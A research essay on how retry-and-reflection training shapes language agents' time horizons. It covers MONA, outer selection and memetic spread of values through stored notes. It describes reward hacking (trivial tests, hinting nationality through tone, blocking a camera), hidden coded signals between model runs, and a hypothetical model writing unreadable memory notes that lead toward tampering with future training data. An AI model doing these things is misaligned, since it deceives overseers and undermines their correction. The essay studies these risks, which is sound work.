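The earliest method, *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023), rewarded only the reflections. It trained a small model to write them for a larger one, GPT-3 or GPT-4, whose weights the researchers couldn't change, and treated the larger model as part of the environment. The reward for a reflection was the next attempt's score minus the current attempt's. MAGE also subtracts the current score, but in *Retroformer* this is harmless because a reflection can't change a score that is already fixed.

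When GPT-3 was the actor, it solved 77% of AlfWorld tasks after one retry with reflections from an untrained model, and at least 93% with reflections from a trained one. On Webshop, the training made almost no difference. In one published example, the untrained model listed the actions that had just failed as its plan for the next attempt, while the trained model identified the part of the question that the actor had overlooked.

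Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, also left the actor's weights unchanged, but they wanted lessons that would carry over to new tasks. Their reflection writer reads transcripts from a batch of three or five tasks and rewrites the actor's system prompt, which the actor then uses on tasks it hasn't seen. They instructed the writer to improve performance on future tasks, but based its reward on how well the actor did when it replayed the same batch with the new prompt. They chose this reward so that the writer would fix the problems in the transcripts, and relied on the instructions to keep it from writing advice that works only for that batch.

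The approach mostly worked. On kinds of task the writer hadn't trained on, its prompts beat those of the untrained model in 11 of 12 comparisons. On AlfWorld tasks that involve cooling an object, for example, the success rate rose from 42.4% to 49.2% with batches of three. Results were mixed when the writer was tested in environments very different from those it had trained in. A writer trained on MiniHack, a collection of small grid worlds, did better than the untrained model on four of six AlfWorld task types with batches of five, but worse on all six with batches of three.

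The loop also kept finding better prompts beyond the four revisions in each training loop. In tests with ten revisions, between a third and just over half of the best prompts came after the fourth. This is limited evidence of a long horizon because Shalev and colleagues report the best prompt found so far. That figure can't fall as the loop tries more prompts, and it would also rise in a loop that stored random hints. Training also based each revision's reward on a single replay.

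In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) used one model both to attempt tasks and to reflect on its failures. When the model failed, it wrote a short explanation and tried again. If the second attempt succeeded, the update reinforced only the words of the explanation, not the failed answer or the correct one. The goal was a skill at reflection that didn't depend on the task.

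Although the training rewarded reflections, most of its benefit appeared in first attempts, which the models made without reflecting. On a test of calling software functions, Qwen2-1.5B's first-attempt accuracy rose from 32.6% to 48.6%. Across the four models trained on that task, first-attempt accuracy rose by an average of 7.8 points, while the additional gain from reflecting and retrying grew only from 3.5 to 4.7 points. Bensal and colleagues suspect that the training improved the models' reasoning in general.

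A similar effect could have helped LaMer's first attempts on Sokoban keep up with GiGPO's with a third of the practice. The effect also means that rewarding only the notes changes the actor when the same weights act and reflect. But the experiment measured accuracy, so it can't show whether the actor also became more inclined to look ahead.

At the other extreme, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, assign credit to everything the model writes. Their method, MR-Search, trains a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model gives an answer, reflects, searches again and gives another answer. Outside training, it gets no feedback on whether an answer was right.

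For each attempt, the training code compares the reward with the average reward at the same point in other trials on the same question. It adds up these differences from the current attempt through the final one, without discounting later ones, and applies the sum to all the text the model wrote in that turn, but not to the text the search engine returned.

Xiao and colleagues also ran the experiment that best isolates credit across attempts. They set the discount to zero, so the model still reflected and retried during training but got no credit for the results of later attempts. Its average accuracy over seven sets of questions was 43.8%, compared with 46.0% for the full method, MR-Search, and 43.5% for Search-R1, which trains on single attempts. Nearly all of the gain over single-attempt training depended on credit from later attempts. Both versions of MR-Search made the same number of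 first attempts, so a difference in practice can't explain the gap between them, as it might in the comparison between LaMer and GiGPO. But the gap is only about two points, and it doesn't show what the model did differently in its early attempts.

Another variant rewarded only the last two attempts, not the first two. This lowered accuracy on all seven sets of questions but raised it from 41.3% to 43.2% on an eighth set that requires longer searches. Leaving early attempts unrewarded seems to help only when there is a lot to find out.

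The table compares the methods by the text they reward and by how far ahead the reward for a reflection reaches.

| Method | Text that gets credit | Results that count for a reflection | Does the training change the actor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retroformer (Yao and colleagues) | reflections | the next attempt | no |
| Prompt rewriting (Shalev and colleagues) | rewritten prompts | one replay of the same tasks | no |
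| Reflect, Retry, Reward (Bensal and colleagues) | reflections | the next attempt | yes, through shared weights |
| LaMer (Jiang and colleagues) | actions and reflections | the next attempt, possibly later ones | yes |
| MR-Search (Xiao and colleagues) | everything the model writes | all remaining attempts, equally | yes |

In the first two methods, training gives only the writer an incentive to consider later attempts, because the actor's weights don't change.

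The model that writes the reflections can also have a short horizon. In the version of the room-booking task where Cedar closes after the second attempt, a reward that depends only on the next attempt favors the note "Book Cedar". MR-Search-style credit favors the advice to search page by page, which has 1.60 expected successes compared with 1.05 for "Book Cedar".

Under LaMer, "Book Cedar" would earn more reward than the other note even if reflections got credit for every later attempt. Trials end at the first success, so the third attempt matters only in the rare case where Cedar fails in the second. If a success in the second attempt counts as 1 and the third is discounted, "Book Cedar" is worth about 0.95 and the other note about 0.90. A developer could describe a model as trained to write reflections that help later attempts whether it learned to plan for the whole trial or just for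 the next attempt.

### What the training leaves open

When a model is trained with credit from later attempts, its incentivized episode covers the whole trial. It will probably choose some early actions for their effect on later attempts, at least in the sense that training favored those actions because of that effect. The MR-Search experiment supports this, since setting the discount to zero took that credit away and removed most of the gain. Of the ways a model in a retry loop could come to optimize over a trial, training with credit from later attempts has the most direct evidence.

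A model trained this way may not represent the later attempts as something to bring about. In LaMer, the actor's prompt doesn't mention that a retry will follow. It has a place for past reflections, which is empty in the first attempt. During training, whenever that place was empty, two more attempts were available if the current one failed. The actor could have learned to open informative cells when there are no reflections and to follow the reflections when there are some. This rule would help over the whole trial, and the model could follow it without any idea of a next attempt.

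Success on unfamiliar tasks doesn't show whether the model has goals that reach past the current attempt, either. Jiang and colleagues trained LaMer on four kinds of AlfWorld task and tested it on two others. It succeeded 81.0% and 50.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for single-attempt training. A goal of solving the task by the end of the trial would transfer to new tasks, but so would a habit of looking around first and using the notes afterward.

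The sacrifice test's control, in which no later attempt follows, could help separate a habit from a goal here too. Researchers could run the trained actor with an empty memory and tell it this is its only attempt. If it had been exploring for the sake of later attempts, its success rate on MineSweeper should rise toward GiGPO's. But the training prompts never varied in this way, so the actor may have learned to ignore anything unusual in them. It would be better to train the model with different numbers of attempts, state the number each time, and then test it with numbers it hadn't seen.

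It is also unclear how far a goal would reach if the model had one. MR-Search and MAGE trained models on three attempts, and the models kept improving when allowed more, so what they learned still helps after the third attempt. But using notes well in a fifth attempt requires only skill at using notes, and the model doesn't have to give anything up to do it.

None of these methods updated the model based on what happened after a trial ended. As in Carlsmith's gold-coin example, the training could therefore leave a model wanting to solve the task eventually, or caring about other tasks too, as long as it never had a chance during training to trade success in the current trial for success elsewhere. Finding out whether the model had such a goal would require offering it that trade after training.

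## Rewarding a reflection on a judge's forecast

Training code that rewards a reflection for the next attempt's actual result has to wait for that attempt to finish. Developers can avoid the wait by having a judge, either a person or another model, read each reflection immediately and estimate how much it will help. The estimate serves as the reward, and the weights change before the next attempt begins. This may not keep the reflection writer myopic, even though nothing that happens later can affect the update. The judge's estimate is about later attempts, so the training could still teach the writer to think about them.

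### Results and forecasts of results

Carlsmith considers a model that acts at time 1 and collects gold coins at time 5. In one version, the update comes at time 6 and depends on how many coins the model got. In the other, a supervisor predicts the number at time 2 and applies the update at time 3. If the prediction is perfect, the two updates are identical. Carlsmith admits that if the incentivized episode runs to time 5 in the first version, it plausibly should in the second too, even though the definition of an incentivized episode leaves predictions out. Carlsmith notes that the time horizon a judge's grades encourage in the model depends mainly on how far ahead the judge looks.

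For a retry loop, let *p(m)* be the actual chance that the next attempt passes after note *m*. The judge's forecast is then

$$\hat{p}(m) = p(m) + e(m)$$

where *e* is the judge's error. Training on results rewards a note by *p* on average, and training on forecasts rewards it by *p + e*. If the error were zero for every note, both would favor the same notes, and the judge would only save time. Any safety benefit has to come from *e*, and in particular from low forecasts for notes that would succeed in ways the judge doesn't understand or wouldn't accept.

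### How MONA works

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method called *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together earn a high reward for something the developers don't want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step *i* with the reward for that step and all later ones:

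$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

MONA cuts off the later rewards and adds an approval term:

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may think as far ahead as it likes but must not use what actually happened next. A follow-up, *MONA three month later*, notes that companies already train chatbots in a similar way, using human ratings of single responses.

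### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. Both methods got the same rewards, but MONA didn't pass the second step's reward back to the first.

In the coding environment, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then code to pass them. A second model graded whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its code did better on held-out tests. The starting point was unusual because the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could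 improve it.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible score without using nationality was

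$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

MONA reached roughly that score. The model with ordinary training scored higher, although its summaries almost never mentioned nationality. It had learned to hint at nationality through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, that model's score fell sharply, while MONA's stayed about the same.

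The third environment was a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from the original team's released data for a neural network:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
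|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also removed the trick from a policy that started training already using it every time, so it did more than prevent the agent from discovering it. But the approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, and few real tasks have an overseer that good.

Heath replaced this ideal overseer with two classifiers, one predicting intended behavior and the other predicting hacking. The reward was the difference between their outputs. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, which lasted 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original work. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence, because an agent that mostly fails at pushing one box is unlikely to manage the longer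 sequence of moves that hacking requires.

### A judge that looks at outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tried approval that depended on results. In the loan environment, they gave each summary to a frozen model, which made the decision, and rewarded the summary according to the decision's outcome. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to it. Using a frozen model removed any incentive for the trained model to coordinate with its own later decisions, but the trained model could still exploit the frozen one.

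Yao and colleagues and Shalev and colleagues trained reflection writers while keeping the actor frozen. If the score has a loophole, this kind of training could favor notes that lead the actor to exploit it, even though the actor's weights never change.

When the same weights write the notes and act on them, notes that look harmless to a person could also carry hidden information for the actor. In the loan environment with ordinary training, the trained model gradually became better than a frozen one at making decisions from its own summaries, so it seems to have developed a partly private code. A retry loop trained on later results could develop something similar.

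Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. The least safe is to play out the rest of the task, observe the reward and use it as the approval, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

Prediction markets fall in between. The paper lists them as a possible source of approval but warns that traders might notice the hidden nationality signal and correctly predict a high reward. *MONA three month later* goes further and rules out highly accurate simulators, such as prediction markets. Limiting a forecaster's accuracy is odd, but the limit follows from the role of *e*, because a judge that predicts the score perfectly will also approve of every trick that raises it.

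### Applying MONA to a retry loop

To apply MONA to a retry loop, developers could treat the reflection as one step and the next attempt as another. The reflection's reward would be the judge's approval, and the next attempt's score would count only toward that attempt. Farquhar and colleagues did not test this application. Their environments had no reflections or retries, and neither did Heath's.

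It also stretches their definition of a step, which ends whenever the environment responds, so a single attempt contains many steps. If credit were cut between attempts, the actor could still learn multi-step tricks within one attempt.

Suppose the script in the room-booking task is flawed because it reads the number of seats from the booking's description, which the actor can edit. The figures in this table are invented.

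| Note | Chance that the script passes | Judge's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "Check each room's page and book one that seats eight." | 80% | 80% |
| "Book Birch and write 'seats ten' in the description." | 100% | 0% |
| "Book Birch and paste the text from Cedar's page into the description." | 100% | 5% |

Training on results favors the second and third notes. The judge recognizes the second as cheating and gives it no reward. It doesn't recognize the third as cheating, but it forecasts failure because it sees no reason why pasted text would make a six-seat room suitable. MONA is designed for cases like the third note, where a judge that can't detect a trick still doesn't reward it, because the judge doesn't know that the trick would work.

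The same ignorance makes the judge reject good notes that it doesn't understand. One of the best prompts Melcer and colleagues found contained a false claim about the logic puzzles, and a judge who spotted the error might have given the prompt a low grade. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to miss some excellent strategies for this reason, and in 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time.

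### The argument that forecasts create foresight

Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic of myopic optimization, argued in 2020 that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce a model that thinks myopically. His argument can be applied to a model that writes reflections.

1. To train a capable writer with immediate grades, the judge has to grade each reflection by how much it is likely to help later.
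2. To earn high grades, the writer has to find reflections that the judge will expect to help.
3. If the judge forecasts well, a good way to find them is to predict what would happen after each possible reflection.
4. Training strengthens ways of choosing that earn high grades.
5. So the writer may come to choose reflections by their expected later results, even though those results never influenced an update.

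For example, a coding model might add one feature to a product in each training episode. A programmer immediately grades the feature by guessing how many users it will attract. Over time, the model learns to simulate a feature's release and count the users. Its estimates agree with the programmer's, so it earns high grades and training strengthens the habit. The model now chooses features for the user growth it expects months later, although each episode ended when the programmer gave a grade.

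Ngo also gives a mathematical version. Let *M(s, a)* be the immediate grade for action *a* in situation *s*, and let *s′* be the situation that follows. Then the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

makes the same behavior optimal under ordinary training, which counts all later rewards. So for any myopic training setup there is a non-myopic one with the same ideal policy, at least if the agent can't tamper with the training. Farquhar and colleagues prove something similar in the other direction. If the approval perfectly forecasts the reward that an optimal policy would go on to collect, MONA also produces an optimal policy for that reward. If the reward has a loophole, this policy will use it.

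The mathematics is less damaging to MONA than it looks, because it compares how well behaviors would score, not how a trained network decides what to do. It also works for any grades, even random ones, and an agent trained on random grades need not be planning ahead. The third premise matters more. It is plausible for a strong model on unfamiliar tasks, where no simple rule identifies a good note, but much less so if the writer can earn high grades by naming the step that failed and suggesting a specific fix.

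### What the judge doesn't foresee

The best reply is that the model may think about the future, but what matters is which futures training rewards it for bringing about. Suppose the coding model realizes that a feature would attract thousands of users in a way the programmer hasn't thought of. The programmer expects few users and gives a low grade. The model gets no reward for the users it correctly foresaw, so training pushes it toward features whose benefits the programmer can foresee and approve. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about strategies the overseer can't understand, which earn no extra approval and probably take the agent some effort to carry out.

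So even if the reflection writer understood the pasted-text trick, it would lose reward by recommending it. Training on results lacks this protection. The reply is convincing about incentives, but it doesn't show that the writer lacks a cross-attempt goal. If the writer's forecasts almost always agree with the judge's during training, a writer whose goal is for later attempts to succeed will produce the same notes as one whose only goal is high grades. Their notes could differ later, when the writer notices something a judge would miss.

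Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee the resulting behavior. According to the follow-up, the method also doesn't directly address goal misgeneralization, where a model learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the intended one. Carlsmith thinks forecasts could increase this risk because they are noisier than results. An evaluator may be able to tell that a plan will probably make a company succeed in three years, but not whether it will also harm outsiders. Training then can't distinguish a model that cares about the harm from one that doesn't.

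The writer also has an incentive to make its notes look more helpful than they are. Ngo argues that this problem can extend over many steps. In one example, a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor grades each paragraph by predicting the rest of the book. If the planned book contains propaganda, a supervisor who predicts it in enough detail may be persuaded by it and reward the opening paragraph. A less detailed prediction would avoid this but might be too vague to train a good novelist. Judging a reflection is easier when the judge only needs to know whether a room seats eight than when the note is about a long research project.

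A test for a cross-attempt goal would need a case where the writer knows the judge's forecast is wrong. The earlier version of the room-booking task, with two attempts left and space for one sentence, could provide one, because the writer knows that Cedar will be closed in the third attempt but the judge doesn't.

| Note | Successes the judge expects | Successes the writer should expect |
|---|---|---|
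| "Book Cedar." | 1.90 | 1.05 |
| "Open the room pages one by one and book the first room that seats eight." | 1.60 | 1.60 |

If the writer's goal is a high grade, it should recommend Cedar, but if its goal is for the remaining attempts to succeed, it should recommend the search despite the lower grade. Researchers would have to run this test after training, because training on such cases would teach the writer to agree with the judge. They would also need a control in which the second attempt is the last. Booking Cedar is then better for both the grade and the result, so a writer that still recommends the search is probably following a habit.

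## Selecting among whole runs

Grading each reflection immediately keeps later results out of the weight updates, but developers can still use those results to choose which models or notes to keep. A team might train twenty copies of a model and release the one that did best in the final week, or maintain fifty stores of notes and delete those whose agents scored worst. Such *outer selection* keeps or copies whole models, prompts or stores of notes based on their scores over several attempts. It can favor an agent that accepts lower scores early to get higher scores later, even if every update pushed the agent to stop doing so.

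Krueger and colleagues built the clearest demonstration, using learners so small that most of the effect can be worked out by hand.

### A game against one's past self

The sacrifice test resembles their game, in which an agent cooperates or defects against its own previous move. Each combination of moves earns the following reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
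| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Each defection gains 0.5 immediately and loses 1 at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent that alternates receives 0.5 and −1 in turn, for an average of −0.25.

The agent gets no input, not even a record of its last move. Its policy is a single number that sets how likely it is to defect. REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, adjusts that number using only the reward for the current step. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know which training procedures keep a learner myopic when it is meant to be, so they counted cooperation as a failure. With REINFORCE alone, the agents almost always learned to defect, as intended.

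### Adding population-based training

*Population-based training* runs many learners side by side and periodically copies the successful ones over the unsuccessful ones. After each interval of *T* steps, it does the following:

1. It ranks the learners by performance.
2. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including both their policies and their training settings.
3. It randomly changes everyone's training settings, such as the size of the update steps.

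Developers normally use the method to find good settings. In this experiment, it ranked the agents by their reward on the last step of the interval, while REINFORCE continued its myopic updates between rankings. The rewards stayed the same, but the agents now often learned to cooperate.

Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Cooperation appeared when the population was large and the intervals between copying steps were short. A large population is more likely to include a few agents that happen to cooperate a lot, and copying can then spread their policy. Short intervals mean more rounds of copying and fewer myopic updates in between to undo the result.

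The same thing happened in a prediction task with no actions or rewards. A learner had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But whenever it guessed more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number became perfectly predictable at the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 added about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and removed the first number's variance from the error at the next. Learners trained in the ordinary way didn't exploit this. With population-based training and a large population, learners often guessed high, which worsened their current score but made the problem easier later.

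Neither learner could have planned this, because a policy of one or two numbers can't represent the next step. As with the loop that stored random hints, the process around the learner did the searching. Outer selection can therefore lead a learner to make the choices a patient agent would make, even if the learner can't plan ahead.

### Why selection favored cooperation

One explanation is that the outer process scores behavior over a longer period than the inner one. To test this separately, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the policy to raise the total reward over the last *T* steps. The agents cooperated only when *T* was greater than 1.

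The arithmetic roughly fits. Suppose the policy stays the same for *T* steps. An agent that always cooperates pays 0.5 at every step. It collects the extra point at every step except the first, because the first step's bonus depends on a move made before the scoring began. Compared with always defecting, its total is higher by

$$(T - 1) - \frac{T}{2} = \frac{T}{2} - 1$$

which is −0.5 for one step, zero for two and positive from three onward.

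This can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step. Krueger and colleagues attribute that result to a correlation between an agent's current policy and its previous move. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its latest reward tends to include the bonus.

Suppose an agent has cooperated with probability *q* for at least two steps. Its expected reward on any one step is

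$$q - 0.5\,q - 0.5 = \frac{q - 1}{2}$$

The first *q* comes from the previous move and the 0.5*q* from the current one. REINFORCE treats the previous move as fixed, so it responds only to the reward lost by cooperating and pushes *q* down. Population-based training uses the same reward from the same step, but it compares agents by the whole reward, which rises with *q*, so it pushes *q* up.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The table shows the rewards if the best agent's policy overwrites the worst agent's after every step.

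| Step | First agent | Second agent | Other three | What the copying does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | the second agent becomes a defector |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | the second agent's policy overwrites the first's, and both still defect |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | one of the two becomes a cooperator again |

Defection spreads for one step because a new defector still benefits from its last cooperative move. Then the benefit runs out, and by the payoffs all five agents are cooperating again after the fifth step. (The paper describes the first two steps as a cycle that repeats, but once both agents have defected, neither has a bonus left to collect.)

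### A myopic learner that cooperated without outer selection

Correlation alone can be enough to produce cooperation, without a population or an outer process. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Here the estimate was the average reward the action had earned so far, with no weight on later steps, and the agent picked an action at random one time in ten. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time.

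Defecting would look better if the agent had cooperated and defected equally often beforehand, because cooperating would then average −0.5 and defecting 0. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous move gets a skewed sample. Its cooperative moves usually follow other cooperative moves and earn 0, while its defections often follow defections and earn −0.5.

In the cooperating runs, the average rewards for cooperating and defecting both stayed around −0.07. Given the reward table, about 93% of cooperative moves followed a cooperative move, compared with about 43% of defections. This balance can last because a stray defection after cooperation earns 0.5 and raises the average for defecting, but repeated defections then earn −0.5 each and lower it again.

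This result is more fragile than it appears from the three runs in five. In a larger set, 10 of 30 agents mostly cooperated, and only after the researchers gave each agent one made-up memory of defecting twice in a row and set its first "previous move" to cooperation. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect. Once established, however, cooperation was still present after 50,000 steps.

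Carlsmith isn't certain that policy gradient methods are immune to this. If an update depends on whether the reward was better than expected, and an agent starts from a good position without knowing why, the update could reinforce the policy that got it there. The one-number agents trained with REINFORCE alone showed no such effect, but each of their moves was drawn independently with nearly the same probability, so there was little correlation to exploit. A language model that can see its notes is more likely to make correlated moves.

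### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the bonus to a competitor, which lowers the cooperator's rank and raises the competitor's. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of copying, the next round comes before any learner returns to an environment it has influenced.

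Swapping brought cooperation and high guesses down to nearly the level of ordinary training. It also kept every Q-learning agent from settling into mostly cooperating, which makes sense because an agent's previous move no longer affects its own reward. However, when the population was small and copying was frequent (ten learners, copying every step), the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

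The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the system predicts what the user will click, and it puts an article at the top of the page. Users become more interested in the topics they see there. User types that like their top articles return more often, and the others return less often. The system's score depends on how accurate its predictions are, so it again has an incentive to end up with users who are easier to predict.

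Population-based training with 20 systems made predictions accurate sooner than training without it. It also changed the mix of users faster and shifted their interests further. The site typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Better predictions could explain some of these changes, so Krueger and colleagues compared systems at the same level of accuracy. Selection was associated with larger changes in the users above 60% accuracy and smaller changes at low accuracy. The researchers infer that only fairly good predictors can benefit from changing their audience.

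The simulation is crude, and the researchers built it so that recommendations always change users to some extent. But selection increased the change, even though it ranked the systems only by accuracy. Context swapping did little to reduce this. Without population-based training, swapping mainly slowed learning. The researchers suspect that the copies of the site had diverged, so a system suited to one audience was a poor fit for the next.

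### Retry loops that keep whatever scored best

A developer can run many Reflexion loops with different prompts or notes and keep the best ones. Which loops the developer keeps depends heavily on the score. Suppose one prompt leads the actor to take the sacrifice test's safe action every time, which has a 60% chance of success. Another leads it to probe first, which has a 30% chance of success but makes success certain on later attempts. Each trial has three attempts.

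| Score used for selection | Safe prompt | Probing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average of all three | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Third attempt | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Selecting on the first attempt removes the probing prompt, while selecting on the last strongly favors it because the early failure doesn't count.

Say one prompt in a hundred is a probing one, and the developer copies prompts in proportion to their success in the third attempt. Each round multiplies the ratio of probing to safe prompts by 1/0.6, so after *n* rounds the expected ratio is about

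$$\frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{5}{3}\right)^n$$

which passes 1 at the ninth round. With a hundred prompts, that takes 2,700 attempts. The developer never rewarded an early failure, and nobody needs to have written a prompt with later attempts in mind.

The correlation mechanism could also work here, even if a developer tries to avoid favoring sacrifice by ranking prompts only on their most recent attempt. The notes in view during that attempt were written under the same prompt, so a prompt that had the actor list every room's size in the previous attempt gets credit for the list in the scored one. The bias disappears if all prompts start the scored attempt with the same notes, or with none.

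A developer could adapt context swapping to a retry loop by giving each prompt the notes that another prompt produced. If one prompt spends an attempt surveying rooms and a rival gets the survey, surveying no longer helps the prompt that did it. But the developer often wants the agent to survey rooms, because a retry loop exists to make later attempts go better. Cooperation counted as a failure in the game only because the researchers had decided that the agent should be myopic. The news simulation also suggests that swapping would work badly once the prompts' notes covered different tasks.

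Selection may preserve only an instruction, such as "look up all the room sizes first", which the developer can delete. When the selection is among trained models instead, whatever produces the sacrifice is in the weights and could appear in other tasks.

### How strong the selection is

Carlsmith describes a case in which a developer trains 1,000 agents to play the computer game StarCraft, updates each agent's weights over 100 games, and keeps the agent that does best in the last game. If an agent could sacrifice reward in earlier games to play better in the final one, there would be at least some selection pressure to do so. But Carlsmith adds that outer loops like this one may be much weaker than gradient descent, depending on the details.

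One likely reason is that, in the example, selection happens only once, and picking one agent out of 1,000 conveys about as much information as ten yes-or-no choices. Gradient descent adjusts all of an agent's weights repeatedly over the 100 games. If sacrificing reduces reward within a game, those updates push against it throughout, and an agent that still sacrifices at the end must have resisted them.

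REINFORCE also worked against selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiment, but selection often won. It had two advantages there that it lacks in the StarCraft example. Agents were copied repeatedly during training, and each policy was a single number, so a population of 1,000 could cover nearly every possible policy. With billions of weights, even a large population covers almost none of them. The experiment shows that outer selection can overpower a myopic gradient, but it is poor evidence of how often this would happen when developers choose among a few large models.

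Carlsmith is more confident that looser kinds of selection are generally weak enough, relative to gradient descent, to ignore when estimating how likely a model is to scheme. One example is researchers trying out learning algorithms and keeping those that work. Another is that models that are good at getting themselves propagated tend to become more common over time.

This comparison matters less for a retry loop with fixed weights, because no gradient updates counteract selection while the loop runs. Even weak selection can then determine which notes remain, given enough rounds and a reliable score. In the example above, a safe prompt passes the third attempt 60% of the time, so one trial usually isn't enough to distinguish it from the probing prompt. After five trials of three attempts each, there is still about an 8% chance that the safe prompt has passed every third attempt, so ranking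 the two reliably takes at least 15 attempts per prompt.

Selection also needs different notes to choose from. The model proposes plans on purpose when it writes reflections, so selection among its notes could be much faster than selection among random variants, but the results depend on what the model is inclined to write.

### Can a long-term aim spread through stored notes?

In the cases so far, a program decides what to copy. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Alex Mallen describes how a model could do this itself. The model writes a rare disposition into long-term memory, later runs read it, and the disposition becomes more common or stronger. Mallen calls this "memetic spread" and argues that long-term, influence-seeking values are especially likely to spread this way, because a model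 that has them also has a reason to pass them on.

In Mallen's example, a model sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually responds only within the task at hand, but occasionally it writes a prominent note, in a memory that humans can't read, to make later runs care more about the issue. Over many runs, the concern could grow into a motive for secretly tampering with the training data of future models. Mallen adds that the concern itself might be justified.

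A test before release might miss this disposition, since the model rarely shows it at that point. Testers can fill a memory with artificial notes, but they can't easily reproduce months of notes that a model wrote in response to earlier ones, or the selection that determined which notes remained.

When Mallen wrote the post, there were no clear examples of such spread. A later post, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, cites the period when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as a case of an accidental trait spreading from run to run. This case supports the claim that text can carry a trait between runs of a model with fixed weights, but the trait was not obviously long-term. The Redwood post calls spread during use the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against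 its developer, but says this was still quite unlikely for the models of early 2026 because they were unreliable, bad at hiding what they did and weak at long-term planning.

### The dispute over which notes win

Commenters on Mallen's original post debate at length whether selection among notes favors long-term aims. One, called the critic below, doubts that it does, and another defends the argument.

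The critic's main objection is that selecting for long-term results is slow, because each round of selection has to wait for them. A developer who keeps notes according to how much they help with six-month projects will get through few rounds. If the rounds are short, notes that help quickly will spread before notes that help later have shown any benefit. The danger depends roughly on the strength of selection multiplied by how far ahead the results lie, and the critic sees no reason for that product to be larger among notes than in training.

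In a hypothetical example of this trade-off, one note raises success to 80% immediately. Another has the actor spend part of its time collecting information, so success is 40% for four attempts and 100% afterward.

| Attempts before each review | Successes with the quick note | Successes with the patient note | Reviews in 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 15 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 5 |
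| 20 | 16.0 | 17.6 | 3 |

A loop that reviews its notes every four attempts deletes the patient note at the first review. A loop that reviews them every 20 attempts would keep it, but would select only three times in 60 attempts instead of 15. This supports the critic as long as the score covers all the attempts since the last review. If the score covers only the latest attempt, the patient note scores higher from the fifth attempt onward.

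The defender replies that dangerous aims could prevail even if they are hard to find. They might arise from an especially ambitious task or from a model reflecting on its goals, and then persist because the model tries to preserve them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a similar sequence, in which a model that at first aims only to score well adopts a more ambitious goal during a large project and passes it on through persistent memory.

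In the table, a note survives because it helps with the task, but in the defender's reply it survives because a model reads it and decides to preserve it. That kind of copying doesn't particularly favor long-term aims. A note that ends with "repeat this line in your next reflection" would also spread, and it contains no aim beyond the next reflection. For a long-term aim to do better than such a note, the model would have to understand how the loop selects notes and use that understanding.

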